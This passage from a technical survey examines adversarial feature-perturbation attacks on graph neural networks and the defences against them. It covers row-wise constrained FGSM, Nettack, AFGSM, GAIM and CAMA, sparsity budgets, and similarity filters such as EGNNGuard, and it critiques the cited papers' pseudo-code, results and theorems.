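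The exact alternative is to rerun the network after each possible flip. This takes 1,433 runs for the 1,433 words of one Cora paper, which is feasible, but almost 3.9 million for all the papers. Integrated gradients with 20 points need 20 gradient computations for deletions and 20 for additions, whatever the number of words. Wu and colleagues compared the methods around one target node, using the effect of removing each node and edge individually as the brute-force reference. Integrated gradients with 20 points reproduced these effects closely, while plain gradients did so less accurately.

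Their attack results support the idea less firmly. Among 100 random nodes, plain JSMA left 4 correctly classified on Cora and 6 on CiteSeer, while IG-JSMA left 0 and 1. But in a separate test on each dataset, plain FGSM had already fooled the network on 39 of 40 targets, leaving little room for improvement. The tables omit IG-FGSM. The attacks could also change edges, and mostly did, so these results don't isolate the benefit of integrated gradients for feature flips.

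### Row-wise constrained FGSM

An attacker who injects new nodes has more freedom than one who edits existing papers, because there is no original text to preserve. Lei and colleagues use this freedom in row-wise constrained FGSM, which fills the feature rows of the injected nodes word by word:

1. The attacker builds a vocabulary of F words from the original texts and gives every injected node a row of zeros.
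2. The sparsity budget S, here the largest share of a row that may be non-zero, sets a limit of F′ = ⌊S·F⌋ words per row.
3. The attacker runs the surrogate on the graph with the injected nodes attached and computes the gradient of the loss for every entry of their rows.
4. A mask sets the gradients of full rows to zero.
5. The attacker flips the B most significant entries among those that remain, wherever in the matrix they lie.
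6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until every row is full.

Lei and colleagues use a separate method to choose the edges. For most of the methods they tried, they add the nodes in batches of a fifth and choose each batch's edges before its words. The attacker does not know the labels of the test papers, so the loss measures the distance from the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph. The attack therefore pushes a paper away from the class the surrogate predicted even when that class was wrong, which may correct some errors.

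The text and the pseudo-code differ on step 5. The text ranks entries by gradient, and "most significant" only makes sense if magnitude counts. The pseudo-code replaces each gradient with its sign, then subtracts 1 for words already present. Every absent word with a positive gradient therefore scores 1, whatever the gradient's size, and the sorting routine's order for ties determines which words are chosen. In the six-word example, suppose an injected node starts empty and may hold two words. Ranking by magnitude selects "reward" and "genetic", for a predicted rise of 0.8. Ranking by sign leaves "network", "genetic" and "reward" tied. If the routine breaks ties by column order, it selects "network" and "genetic", for a predicted rise of 0.4. With a 500-word vocabulary, hundreds of words may be tied, so the shortfall could be much larger.

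The pseudo-code also treats deletions differently from the flip-gain rule. Under that rule, removing a word that is present and has a negative slope gives a positive gain, so the attacker should remove it. The pseudo-code gives such a word a score of −2, the lowest possible, so in practice the procedure only adds words.

The text caps the non-zero entries in a row, while the pseudo-code caps flips. The two counts agree if the attacker only adds words, but they differ if it ranks by gain and sometimes deletes, because adding a word and later removing it uses two flips and leaves no non-zero entry. A cap on flips can then leave a row with fewer than F′ words. Under a cap on non-zero entries, the deletion would free the slot, and the procedure might add and delete the same word forever. The cap on flips is therefore stricter, but it guarantees that the loop ends.

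If the experiments used the sign ranking, the method can do more damage than reported. Leirunlin's later code repository, *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, includes the same attack and commands for running it with 60 injected nodes on Cora and a batch size of 50 on PubMed, but its instructions do not specify the ranking rule.

### How much of FGSM remains

FGSM is called "fast" because it needs only one gradient computation per attack. Lei and colleagues use a 500-word vocabulary for Cora and inject 60 nodes. With S at the average density of the original texts, 6%, each node receives 30 words, so the attack makes 1,800 flips. They set B to 1 on this dataset, so each flip needs its own forward and backward pass through the surrogate, for about 1,800 gradient computations. On CiteSeer, 90 nodes with 30 words each need 2,700. PubMed has 400 injected nodes with 50 words each, or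 20,000 flips, but with B at 50 the attack needs only about 400 computations. Their PGD attack on continuous features takes at most 500 steps per batch of nodes, or up to 2,500 in total when the nodes are injected in five batches. The binary attack on Cora is in the same range, so speed no longer distinguishes it from PGD.

An attacker could keep the original speed by computing one gradient and making all 1,800 flips at once. Against a linear network with a single target, this would work just as well, because the gain from each flip never changes. Against a real GCN, a single gradient would not account for the hidden units that earlier flips switch on or off. It would also not account for the softmax, which changes the weight of each target paper in the loss as flips accumulate. Without recomputed gradients, injected nodes attached to the same targets would receive nearly the same words.

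The binary-feature version of FGSM still uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the gradient's sign still gives the direction of each change. It drops ε, the single step and the equal treatment of all coordinates. "Greedy coordinate search guided by gradients" would describe this better, and the method most closely resembles attacks that were never called FGSM.

### Other ways to choose the flips

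Nettack (2018), which the previous section compared with SepAttack, attacks a linear surrogate and scores feature flips by the formula above. For a target t, it computes [Â²]ₜⱼ dᵢ for every editable entry, where d now compares the current class with its strongest rival, and discards entries whose flip would help the correct class. It does the same for edges, makes the single best change and repeats until the budget is used up. The surrogate has no ReLU, so it avoids the local-gradient problem, and the computed gain of a feature flip is the exact change in the surrogate's margin. The remaining error comes from the difference between the linear surrogate and the victim. A feature-only version could sort the entries once for each rival class, because the scores only need recalculating after an edge flip, which changes Â.

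AFGSM, the approximate fast gradient sign method, applies the same simplification to injected nodes. Wang, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020), and Lei and colleagues built their row-wise version on it. They describe AFGSM as linearising the surrogate so that the attacker can solve for the new node efficiently instead of searching. This works because, in the margin formula, once the new node's edges are fixed, its effect on the target is a positive number times the sum of dᵢ over its words. The best row therefore holds the words with the largest positive dᵢ, up to the limit. Lei and colleagues kept the binary features and the gradient, went back to a surrogate with ReLU, and dropped a rule about which words may occur together.

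A targeted universal attack must work on many victims with one set of features. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) proposes attaching a few fake nodes to a few existing ones so that any victim later linked to those existing nodes receives their class. In the linear network, a word is then useful if it favours that class over the classes of many victims. A word that separates only one pair of classes may rank first for a single target but still be a poor choice for a universal attack.

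The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) of 2018 flips edges, although its name resembles that of FGSM. It computes the gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix and changes the link with the best score. GreatX, a software library of graph attacks and defences, includes FGA with an optional feature attack that is off by default. When this option is on, the code checks that the features are binary and applies the flip-gain rule with B = 1: it scores each entry by g(1 − 2x), flips the entry with the highest score and recomputes the gradient.

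However, the published code appears to contain an error. In the default mode, which edits the target itself, it scores only the target's own row, so the position of the best entry is a column number. The code then uses that number as a position in the full matrix, where it always points to row 0, the first node in the dataset. The edge attack has an extra line that restores the target's index, but the feature attack lacks it. The flip therefore lands on the wrong node unless the target is node 0. Since the target's row has not changed, the next round will usually pick the same word and flip it back. Anyone who tested feature attacks with the unmodified function would conclude that they do not work.

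### Whether feature flips work on their own

Even a good rule for choosing words may achieve little without control over the edges. When Lei and colleagues injected 1,500 nodes into ogbn-arxiv with features chosen by row-wise constrained FGSM, the accuracy of a GCN fell from 71.9% to between 70.3% and 53.3%, depending on which of five methods chose the edges. When an attack on papers already in the graph can change both edges and features, it usually uses most of its budget on edges. Wu and colleagues let Nettack change both around one Cora-ML paper with three links. Nettack deleted a link to a similar paper, added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target, and changed no features.

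"Adversarial Examples on Graph Data: Deep Insights into Attack and Defense" reports that feature-only attacks "generally fail" to change the target's predicted class with FGSM, JSMA, Nettack and IG-JSMA. It attributes this to the size of the change: a new edge brings in a whole row of features, while a flip alters one entry, which the target's neighbours can outweigh.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They ran feature versions of five attacks, including Nettack, FGA and PGD. Nettack did the most damage, with an average rank of 1.52 out of five, and FGA came second with 2.56. The average success rate was 94.85% on nodes with few links and 11.92% on nodes with many.

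| | Wu and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs with features | Cora-ML, CiteSeer | Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed |
| Share of nodes for training | 10% | 10% |
| Targets | 40: 10 with the highest scores, 10 with the lowest, 20 random | 50: 10 each with the most links, the fewest links, the largest margin, the smallest margin, and at random |
| Networks attacked | GCN | GCN and three other designs, tuned for each data split |
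| Retraining after the attack | Yes | Tested with and without |
| Feature-only result | "Generally fail", no rates | 94.85% on low-degree nodes, 11.92% on high-degree nodes |

The number of links explains part of the contrast. Retraining cannot explain it, since Ngo and colleagues tested both settings, and neither can the size of the training set. In the linear network, if a target has one neighbour and that neighbour has no other links, the features of each enter the target's score with weight 0.50. With 100 such neighbours, the target's own weight is still about 0.50, but the neighbours' weights add up to 3.59. A flipped word in the target moves the score about as far as before, but if all the papers favour the correct class equally, the margin it has to overcome is four times as large. Wu and colleagues' remark that neighbours drown out a flip therefore holds for well-connected nodes but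 much less for a paper with one citation.

The number of links is probably not the full explanation. Wu and colleagues chose half of their targets at random, and the average Cora paper has about four neighbours, so many of those targets should have been fairly easy. The budgets may also differ, but Wu and colleagues do not state how many words an attack could change when it was limited to features. Ngo and colleagues define one budget for both kinds of change, in which a flipped word counts the same as a flipped edge, and used values from 1 to 5 for edges. They name no budget for the feature experiments, but list 600 combinations, which fits five attacks, four networks, two settings, three datasets and the same five budgets.

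If the cap was five words or fewer, 94.85% is surprisingly high. In the test by Mafi and colleagues, Nettack's success rates were below 20% with five flipped words per paper, which is closer to the 2019 verdict. Tuning may explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it. Ngo and colleagues found that networks with tuned settings were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, at least through edges.

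Ngo and colleagues say that they reused code from GreatX, but the library's faulty function is probably not involved, because an attack that edits the wrong paper could hardly have ranked second. Separately, they describe PubMed's features as binary, although these are word weights.

Their feature experiments also lack the baseline they recommend for edges, an attack that uses no gradients and picks its changes partly at random. With one edge change per target on Cora, that baseline made a GCN misclassify the target in 13.2% of cases without retraining, compared with 29.6% for Nettack. A similar test with random words would show how many of the low-degree nodes are misclassified only when the gradient chooses the words, rather than after almost any edit.

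## Sparsity budgets and what they limit

An attacker who could rewrite every feature of every node would defeat almost any classifier, so researchers cap the changes in several ways. An attack that is small under one cap can be large under another.

| Budget | Usual form |
|---|---|
| Entries per node | At most k changed (or non-zero) entries in each row of X |
| Attacked nodes | At most r rows edited or added |
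| Total changes | At most Δ changed entries in X, or in X and A together |
| Magnitude per entry | Each entry moves by at most λ, or stays within a fixed range |
| Links per injected node | At most b edges for each new node |

A cap of k entries on each of r nodes also limits the total to rk, but a limit on the total alone lets the attacker concentrate the changes on fewer nodes. On the three-paper path, where paper 1 is the target, the graph weights are 0.417, 0.340 and 0.167. Suppose two words are missing from all three papers and have class-weight differences of 0.6 and 0.5. An attacker with three flips in total adds both words to paper 1 and the stronger word to paper 2, which raises the margin by 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.66. An attacker with one flip per paper adds the stronger word to each, which raises it by 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. If the margin starts at −0.6, the first attack succeeds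 and the second fails, although both change three entries.

For papers already in the graph, the effect of the row cap also depends on whether it counts changed or non-zero entries. A cap of 28 changed entries lets an attacker add 28 words to an 18-word paper, bringing it to 46, or delete all 18 and add 10 others. A cap of 28 non-zero entries would rule out the first edit but still let the attacker replace every word.

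### From a share to a number of words

With the 500-word vocabulary of Lei and colleagues, a sparsity budget of S = 0.06 allows 30 words per injected paper, and S = 0.20 allows 100. They compare S with the share of non-zero entries in the real texts:

| Dataset | Average text | Densest text |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.06 (30 words) | 0.17 (85 words) |
| CiteSeer | 0.06 (30 words) | 0.13 (65 words) |
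| PubMed | 0.10 (50 words) | 0.23 (115 words) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.06 (30 words) | 0.33 (165 words) |
| Reddit | 0.04 (20 words) | 0.44 (220 words) |

(Reddit here is a social network graph with 33,434 nodes. The published shares are rounded, so the true average on Cora could be anywhere from 27 to 32 words.)

The average is a more useful reference point than the maximum, which depends on a single text. The average Reddit text has 134 words, but the longest has 3,708. A budget set at the maximum would allow an injected node 11 times the average number of vocabulary words on Reddit and about twice the average on CiteSeer.

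The meaning of a value of S also depends on the vocabulary. S = 0.06 matches the average paper in one version of Cora, but on the standard matrix, with 1,433 columns, it would allow 85 words, almost five times the average of about 18.

### How accuracy falls as S grows

Lei and colleagues combined row-wise constrained FGSM with five methods of choosing the links and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the accuracy of a three-layer GCN, averaged over the five methods.

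| Dataset | No attack | S = 0.06 | S = 0.10 | S = 0.15 | S = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.5% | 46.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 48.8% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 39.2% |
| PubMed | 86.4% | not tested | 45.1% | 44.0% | 43.5% |

Most of the damage comes at the smallest budget tested. On Cora, the GCN lost 40 points with a budget of 30 words per node, and about 10 more when the budget rose to 100. On PubMed, raising the budget from 50 words to 100 lowered the score by only 1.5 points. One likely reason is that an attacker who picks the most useful words first gains less from each later word. Another is that many papers are already misclassified, so pushing them further adds no errors. The experiments did not test budgets below the average density, so they do not show how few words would do serious damage.

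Lei and colleagues write that a 10% drop in accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer requires a budget close to or above the density of the densest real text. Their results for the plain GCN contradict this, since its accuracy fell by 40 points on Cora and 27 on CiteSeer at average density. The claim fits only EGNNGuard, the other network they attacked, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features. On Cora, EGNNGuard lost roughly 9 to 14 points at S = 0.15, just below the maximum text density of 0.17. A sparsity limit alone therefore does little to protect a GCN, and an attacker needs a high budget only when the defender also filters links by similarity.

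A larger budget did not always help the attacker. With AGIA, one of the linking methods, accuracy on CiteSeer was 39.0% at 50 words per node but 43.0% at 75. This can happen because the procedure fills every row with S words and a higher loss does not always mean more errors. If S were only an upper limit, an ideal attacker could leave the extra 25 words unused and do at least as well as at 50.

### What S leaves free

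S does not limit the number of injected nodes or their links, for which Lei and colleagues set separate budgets:

| Dataset | Injected nodes | Links per injected node | Average links per real node | Added links as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60 | up to 20 | 3.9 | 22.7% |
| CiteSeer | 90 | up to 10 | 2.7 | 21.3% |
| PubMed | 400 | up to 25 | 4.5 | 22.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 1,500 | up to 100 | 13.8 | 12.9% |
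| Reddit | 500 | up to 30 | 11.9 | 7.6% |

At S = 0.06, an injected Cora paper has an average number of words but may have five times the average number of links. The 1,200 added links are enough to give each of the roughly 812 test papers one or two adversarial neighbours, in addition to about four real ones.

The GCN's scaling reduces the influence a node gains from extra links but does not cancel it. In a single layer, a node with n links influences each neighbour with a weight proportional to 1/√(n + 1). If the neighbours are alike, a node with 20 links has about half as much influence on each of them as a node with 4 links, but 2.4 times as much in total, so each word in its feature row also has more total influence.

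The results also suggest that the choice of links matters more than the number of words. At S = 0.06 on Cora, accuracy under the five linking methods ranged from 34.1% to 51.7%. Under a baseline labelled "Random", it was 85.0%, only 1.5 points below the clean figure. Lei and colleagues do not define this baseline, but they list it beside the linking methods, so it most likely attaches the injected nodes at random. Roughly quadrupling the baseline's budget, to S = 0.25 or 125 words per node, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 84.2%. Using one of the five linking methods instead lowered it by 33 to 51 points with no extra words.

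The datasets with smaller link budgets also lost less accuracy at average density. On Reddit, where the attack could increase the number of links by only 7.6%, accuracy fell from 62.8% to between 50.7% and 55.8%. This is weak evidence for the importance of links, because Reddit has only two classes and random guessing would be right half the time, so there was little accuracy to lose.

### Attacked nodes against changed features

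*GAIM* edits the features of existing nodes but doesn't change the links. It limits the number of edited nodes, the number of changed entries per node and the range of each entry. As Ma and colleagues do, it excludes the best-connected 10% or 30% of nodes, on the grounds that an attacker could rarely alter such nodes, a celebrity's profile for example.

To choose the edits, the attacker trains a linear surrogate. For each candidate node and each paper within its reach, the attacker uses the surrogate to estimate how much each of the candidate's features affects a rival class's margin over the paper's current class. The attacker moves each feature to whichever end of its range increases that margin and keeps the changes that contribute most, up to the feature budget. If the resulting margin is positive, the candidate is counted as able to flip the paper. A candidate's score is the largest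 number of papers it can flip to any single class. The attacker then edits the highest-scoring candidates, giving each one the feature changes that recur most often among the papers it can flip to that class.

The main experiments allowed edits to 1% of the nodes and 2% of the features on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. On Cora, this means changing 28 words in each of about 24 papers, or fewer than 700 changes in total. The accuracy of a two-layer GCN fell from 86.3% to 67.6%. In a separate ablation, the full attack reduced accuracy to 67.4%, while a version that applied one shared change to all the edited nodes reduced it only to 77.7%. Both versions had the same budget, so the difference of about 10 points came from how the attacker used it.

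*GAIM* then varied the two budgets separately. When the share of edited nodes rose to 5%, the GCN's average accuracy on the three citation graphs fell to 24.5%. When the share of changed features rose from 1% to 5%, accuracy fell gradually and then levelled off. Both tests multiplied the number of permitted changes by five, so the total number of changes does not fully explain the difference.

How the attack ranks its options helps explain this. Each extra feature contributes less than the ones before it, but an extra node can reach papers that the others cannot. The selection rule adds to this advantage by counting each paper towards only one node's score.

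Magnitude may have mattered more on the larger graphs. *GAIM* used a different Reddit graph, with 232,965 nodes and continuous features, and edited 0.1% of the nodes and 5% of the features. These features have no natural range, so an edited entry could take any value between the smallest and largest in the data. The GCN's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 73.1%, while the best competing attack reduced it only to 92.4%. *GAIM* suggests that the wide range caused the large drop. The competing attacks moved features by a fixed distance, so part of the gap may come from the size of the changes rather than the choice of nodes.

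### Magnitude in graph classification

*Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies a different task, in which the network assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. The network computes a hidden representation for every node and adds these up, and a final layer classifies the sum. The paper's attack, CAMA, ranks the nodes by how much each contributes to the score of a class and edits the top r.

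The edit is the shared FGSM step of Ma and colleagues. It moves the K features with the largest total gradients by λ in each of the r chosen nodes, changing rK entries in total. In the main experiments, the attacker edited 10% of the nodes and 10% of the features, with λ = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues applied the same noise to nodes chosen in different ways, which isolates the effect of node choice better than most comparisons do. On COX2, a set of 467 molecules averaging 41 nodes each, a GCN lost 17.3 points when the nodes were random, 25.5 when they had the highest PageRank (a measure of how central a node is), and 52.7 when CAMA chose them. On PROTEINS, the losses were only 1.3, 1.5 and 2.2 points.

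None of these budgets cover the number of attempts, which gives CAMA an advantage. It ranks the nodes separately for each class and once overall, then tries each ranking in turn until an attack succeeds, so with two classes it gets up to three attempts per graph. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the other methods could also try again, so some of CAMA's lead may come from its extra attempts.

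In an experiment on MUTAG, another set of molecules, accuracy fell as the attacker edited more nodes, and it fell sharply as λ grew. The experiment kept K fixed, so it does not show how much the number of features affected accuracy.

The linear approximation explains why magnitude is so powerful here. Doubling λ doubles the predicted effect of every change, while doubling K less than doubles the total because the added features have smaller slopes. Extra nodes also tend to add less, because they all contribute to the same graph label and CAMA picks the most important ones first. In node classification, by contrast, an extra node can let the attack reach new papers, which is why the node budget mattered so much in *GAIM*. Binary features have no magnitude to increase, but Lei and colleagues' attacker could amplify the words by changing links, which neither of the other feature attacks could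 do.

### What a count of entries can justify

Researchers give several reasons for limiting the number of changed features, and a count serves some of them better than others. Lei and colleagues use the limit to keep the attack realistic, since a text of limited length has room for only so many required words. This makes sense, because a natural abstract gets harder to write as the number of required words grows. But the count doesn't restrict which words go together, so thirty words from one subject use as much of the budget as thirty from seven unrelated subjects.

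The rule that Lei and colleagues dropped from AFGSM did restrict word combinations, by requiring any two words in an injected row to appear together in at least one real text. They considered it ineffective because 97.0% of word pairs on Cora, 98.2% on CiteSeer and almost all on PubMed already satisfy it. That argument is convincing for PubMed but less so for Cora. Thirty words form 435 pairs, so if 3% of pairs are forbidden, a random set of 30 words will contain about 13 forbidden pairs. The rule could therefore have excluded many combinations on Cora, though a row that obeyed it might still be impossible to turn into a sensible abstract.

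Stealth is another common reason for a sparsity budget. *GAIM* describes its 2% limit as keeping the edits "subtle and inconspicuous", but the limit looks small only because it is a percentage of a large vocabulary. Measuring the edits as a share of the words in the paper being edited would better show how much a reader might notice.

For injected nodes, a low count hides one obvious sign of an attack. At S = 0.20, every injected Cora paper has 100 vocabulary words, while the densest real paper has 85, so a defender could remove all 60 injected papers with a simple threshold and lose no real ones. This filter no longer works at S = 0.06, but the injected papers still all have exactly the same number of words, while real papers vary widely. Each injected paper also has 20 links, which may stand out in a graph where the average is about four. On continuous features, a count is even less informative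 about stealth, since a single extreme value can reveal an attack.

A count of changed features is most useful for comparing attacks, but the comparison is fair only if the attacks are also allowed the same number of added links, size of changes and number of tries. The comparison of the five linking methods on Cora is close to fair because they had the same vocabulary, S, and limits on nodes and links. The gap of almost 18 points between the strongest and the weakest at S = 0.06 can therefore be attributed mainly to how they chose their links.

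## Similarity limits on perturbed features

A sparsity budget does not require an injected paper's words to suit the papers it is linked to. Thirty words about genetic algorithms fit the budget even if all 20 of the paper's links lead to neural-network papers. A defender can spot the mismatch by comparing linked papers, because papers mostly cite others on similar subjects, an example of the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other (homophily). Researchers therefore also limit how much a node may differ from its neighbours, and some restrict word combinations or the length of the feature vector.

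### Removing links between dissimilar papers

Wu and colleagues arrived at a similarity defence through an experiment on one Cora-ML paper. After a Nettack attack, a GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the network learn a weight for every link while it trained on the attacked graph, it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The network had learned low weights for most links to dissimilar papers. Nettack had added every link to a paper that shared no words with this one.

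Learned weights add parameters to the model, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with a simple rule based on Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words that both papers contain, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ are the numbers of words that only one of them contains. Two papers with 18 words each, 4 of them shared, have a similarity of 4/32, or 0.125. The defender deletes every link between papers with a similarity of 0 and then trains the network as usual.

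In a test on 40 target papers per dataset, this rule raised the number classified correctly under FGSM from 1 to 25 on Cora-ML and from 1 to 33 on CiteSeer. Under Nettack, the number rose from 1 to 24 on Cora-ML and from 1 to 31 on CiteSeer. Accuracy on the clean graphs changed by at most 0.2 points, although Wu and colleagues left out runs with unusually low accuracy.

The attacks in this test did not take the defence into account, and they mostly changed links. A single shared word makes the similarity positive, so an attacker who knows the rule can link the target to papers that share one word with it. An attacker who injects papers can include a word from each neighbour.

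### Why injected nodes stand out

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues that injection attacks are especially vulnerable to this kind of defence. Suppose an attacker could harm paper u by linking it to paper v. In a linear network, the attacker can get the same effect by injecting a new node w, linking it to both papers and choosing suitable features for it. The attacker can then keep optimising those features, so injection can do at least as much damage as adding links. But Chen and colleagues also prove that, under this construction, the cosine similarity between w and u never rises as PGD optimises w's features. In practice, it keeps falling.

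Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For binary vectors, it equals the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts.

Chen and colleagues prove that a defender who cuts links with low cosine similarity can make injection attacks less harmful than the added links they imitate. The proof assumes that all papers of a class have identical features, so it doesn't guarantee this for real bags of words. Their experiments still agree with it, since injection attacks had little or no effect against GNNGuard, a 2020 defence that removes such links. Lei and colleagues used a variant called EGNNGuard, which ignores every link with similarity below 0.1.

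### The harmonious adversarial objective

The attacker can respond by including similarity in the quantity to be maximised. Chen and colleagues call this the harmonious adversarial objective. For each injected node u, they add up the features of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours with many links, and compare the sum with u's own features:

rᵤ = Σⱼ Xⱼ / √(deg(j) · deg(u)), hᵤ = cos(Xᵤ, rᵤ)

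Here j runs over the neighbours of u, and deg is a node's number of links. The attacker then maximises

loss + λ · (average of hᵤ over the injected nodes),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the importance of similarity. (Chen and colleagues write the same objective with the signs reversed, as a minimisation.) Both terms are differentiable, so gradient attacks need no other change.

Suppose an injected node has one neighbour, whose text has four words. The node contains one of these words and one other word, so their cosine similarity is 1/√(4 × 2) = 0.35. The attacker can add one more word to the node. An unshared word raises the loss by 0.30 but lowers the similarity to 0.29. Another of the neighbour's words lowers the loss by 0.05 but raises the similarity to 0.58. With a similarity weight of λ = 1, the unshared word improves the objective by 0.24 and the shared word by 0.17, so the attacker picks the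 unshared word. With λ = 2, the improvements are 0.17 and 0.40, so the attacker picks the shared word.

The objective rewards similarity to the neighbours as a group, while EGNNGuard checks each link separately. For example, an injected node might have 20 neighbours that share no words with each other but have the same number of words and the same number of links. If the node copies the text of one neighbour, hᵤ is 1/√20, or about 0.22. This is well above 0.1, but EGNNGuard would still cut the links to the other 19 neighbours.

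Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that attacks with this objective broke similarity-based defences in experiments covering 38 defended models and six datasets. However, an attack that must preserve similarity does less damage to an undefended network. The objective also makes dense vectors easier to turn back into text, as discussed in a later section.

### How many foreign words a similarity limit allows

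Lei and colleagues derive how far a cosine limit restricts the attacker on binary features. Suppose the target's text has k vocabulary words. The injected text may have at most m words, of which a also occur in the target's text and b do not. Lei and colleagues assume that the b words belong to other classes. The cosine similarity is a/√(k(a + b)), and it must be at least c. According to their Theorem 1, the largest possible b is

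⌊m − c√(mk)⌋,

or 0 if this is negative.

For the proof, let n = a + b be the number of words the attacker actually uses. The similarity limit requires a ≥ c√(nk), so

b = n − a ≤ n − c√(nk) = √n (√n − c√k).

The right-hand side is positive only if n exceeds c²k. Above that, both factors grow with n, so the attacker does best to use the whole budget, n = m. This gives b ≤ m − c√(mk), rounded down because b must be a whole number.

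For a target with 30 words, the average on Cora, the limits are:

| Required similarity | Foreign words, m = 30 | Foreign words, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 27 | 46 |
| c = 0.5 | 15 | 30 |

At EGNNGuard's threshold, an injected paper of average density needs to share only 3 of its 30 words with the target. (Lei and colleagues state the theorem for similarities strictly above c but prove it for similarities of at least c. The strict version would lower the two entries for m = 30 to 26 and 14.)

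Lei and colleagues write that the attacker can add foreign words as long as m ≥ k. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bound is positive whenever m exceeds c²k. For k = 30 and c = 0.1, c²k is 0.3, so even a two-word text can include one foreign word, with a similarity of 0.13, which is above c. If m is below c²k, no text passes, even one made up entirely of the target's words.

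The proof also omits the constraint that the two texts can share at most k words. This matters when c√(mk) exceeds k, or equivalently when m exceeds k/c². With c = 0.1 and k = 30, m would have to exceed 3,000, but the vocabulary has only 500 words. With c = 0.5 and the same k, m only has to reach 121. For m = 125, the formula gives 94 foreign words, but the true maximum is 90, which the attacker reaches by using all 30 of the target's words and leaving 5 words of the budget unused.

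A more serious limitation is that the theorem measures damage by counting foreign words. Lei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some of these words may do no harm and that each additional one may matter less. In the linear GCN, the damage depends on each word's class-weight difference, so three shared words that strongly favour the correct class could cancel many weak foreign ones.

The theorem also considers a single target, while an injected Cora paper can have 20 neighbours. If each neighbour requires 3 matching words and the neighbours' texts have no words in common, a paper with 30 words can meet the similarity limit for at most 10 of them. Real papers share words, so the practical limit is higher, but the attacker still has much less choice than the figure of 27 suggests.

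### EGNNGuard as the budget grows

If the theorem predicted real attacks well, EGNNGuard would give little protection at average density. In fact it protects very well there. With ATDGIA, usually the most damaging of the five linking methods against EGNNGuard, the plain GCN's accuracy on Cora fell to 34.1% at S = 0.06, while EGNNGuard's was still 79.2%. Its protection weakened as the budget grew:

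| Words per node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.7% | 74.9% | 86.5% |
| 30 (S = 0.06) | 79.2% | 71.7% | not tested |
| 50 (S = 0.10) | 76.4% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| 75 (S = 0.15) | 71.1% | 64.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 (S = 0.20) | 64.6% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 125 (S = 0.25) | 57.6% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The plain GCN lost most of its accuracy to the first 30 words, but EGNNGuard's losses on Cora grow from 50 words onwards, with successive additions of 25 words lowering accuracy by 5.4, 6.4 and 7.0 points. Lei and colleagues take the decline as evidence that a larger budget lets the attacker add harmful words while staying above the similarity threshold.

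Chance overlap could produce part of the same pattern. If an attacker draws m words at random from a vocabulary of F words, the text will share km/F words on average with a neighbour that has k words, which gives a similarity of about √(km)/F. For k = 30 and F = 500, the similarity is 0.06 with 30 words, reaches 0.1 at 83 words and is 0.11 with 100. Common words make accidental overlap even more likely. A longer text can therefore get past EGNNGuard even if the attacker does not try to resemble the neighbours.

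Lei and colleagues included the harmonious objective in their binary attack, but with a weight of only one millionth, compared with 1 or 10 in their continuous attacks. They give no results for the binary attack without this objective, so its contribution is unknown.

A defender cannot raise the threshold far, because genuine links often have low similarity too. Wu and colleagues call two linked Cora-ML papers similar, though their Jaccard similarity is 0.113. If both texts have the same number of words, their cosine similarity is 0.20, and a threshold of 0.5 would cut the link. Even with a threshold of 0.1, EGNNGuard's clean accuracy is 1.7 points below the GCN's on Cora and 1.1 points below on CiteSeer.

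### Words that never occur together

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) included a test in Nettack for whether a paper's words belong together, which comparing an injected paper with its neighbours doesn't reveal. They argued that a budget alone may not keep changes unnoticeable, and that comparing overall word frequencies would not help much. When two words appear together for the first time, the frequency of each barely changes, but a reader may find the combination odd.

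Their test uses a graph of words, in which a link joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. A random walker starts at one of the paper's original words and takes one step. The probability of reaching a new word i is

p(i) = (1/s) Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ / nⱼ

where j runs over the paper's s original words, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and nⱼ is the number of words linked to j. The attacker may add word i only if p(i) is more than half of the value it would have if i had occurred with every word in the paper. The attacker may delete any word, since deletions create no new combinations.

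Suppose a paper contains "policy", which has 4 partners, and "network", which has 20. The largest possible value of p is the average of 1/4 and 1/20, or 0.15, so the threshold is 0.075. A word that has occurred only with "policy" scores 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred only with "network" scores 0.025 and fails. Co-occurring with a word that has many partners adds little to the score.

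On Cora-ML, the test changed which words Nettack chose. Without the test, the ten words it changed most often in neural-network papers had occurred an average of 4 times in that class, and they included "david", which had never occurred there. With the test, the average was 22, and the words included "bayesian" and "inference". Zügner and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded under their constraints.

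Nettack's test compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so it may allow two new words that have never occurred together. It also cannot handle an injected node that starts without words, because s is then 0. AFGSM avoids both problems by applying its rule to every pair of words in an injected row.

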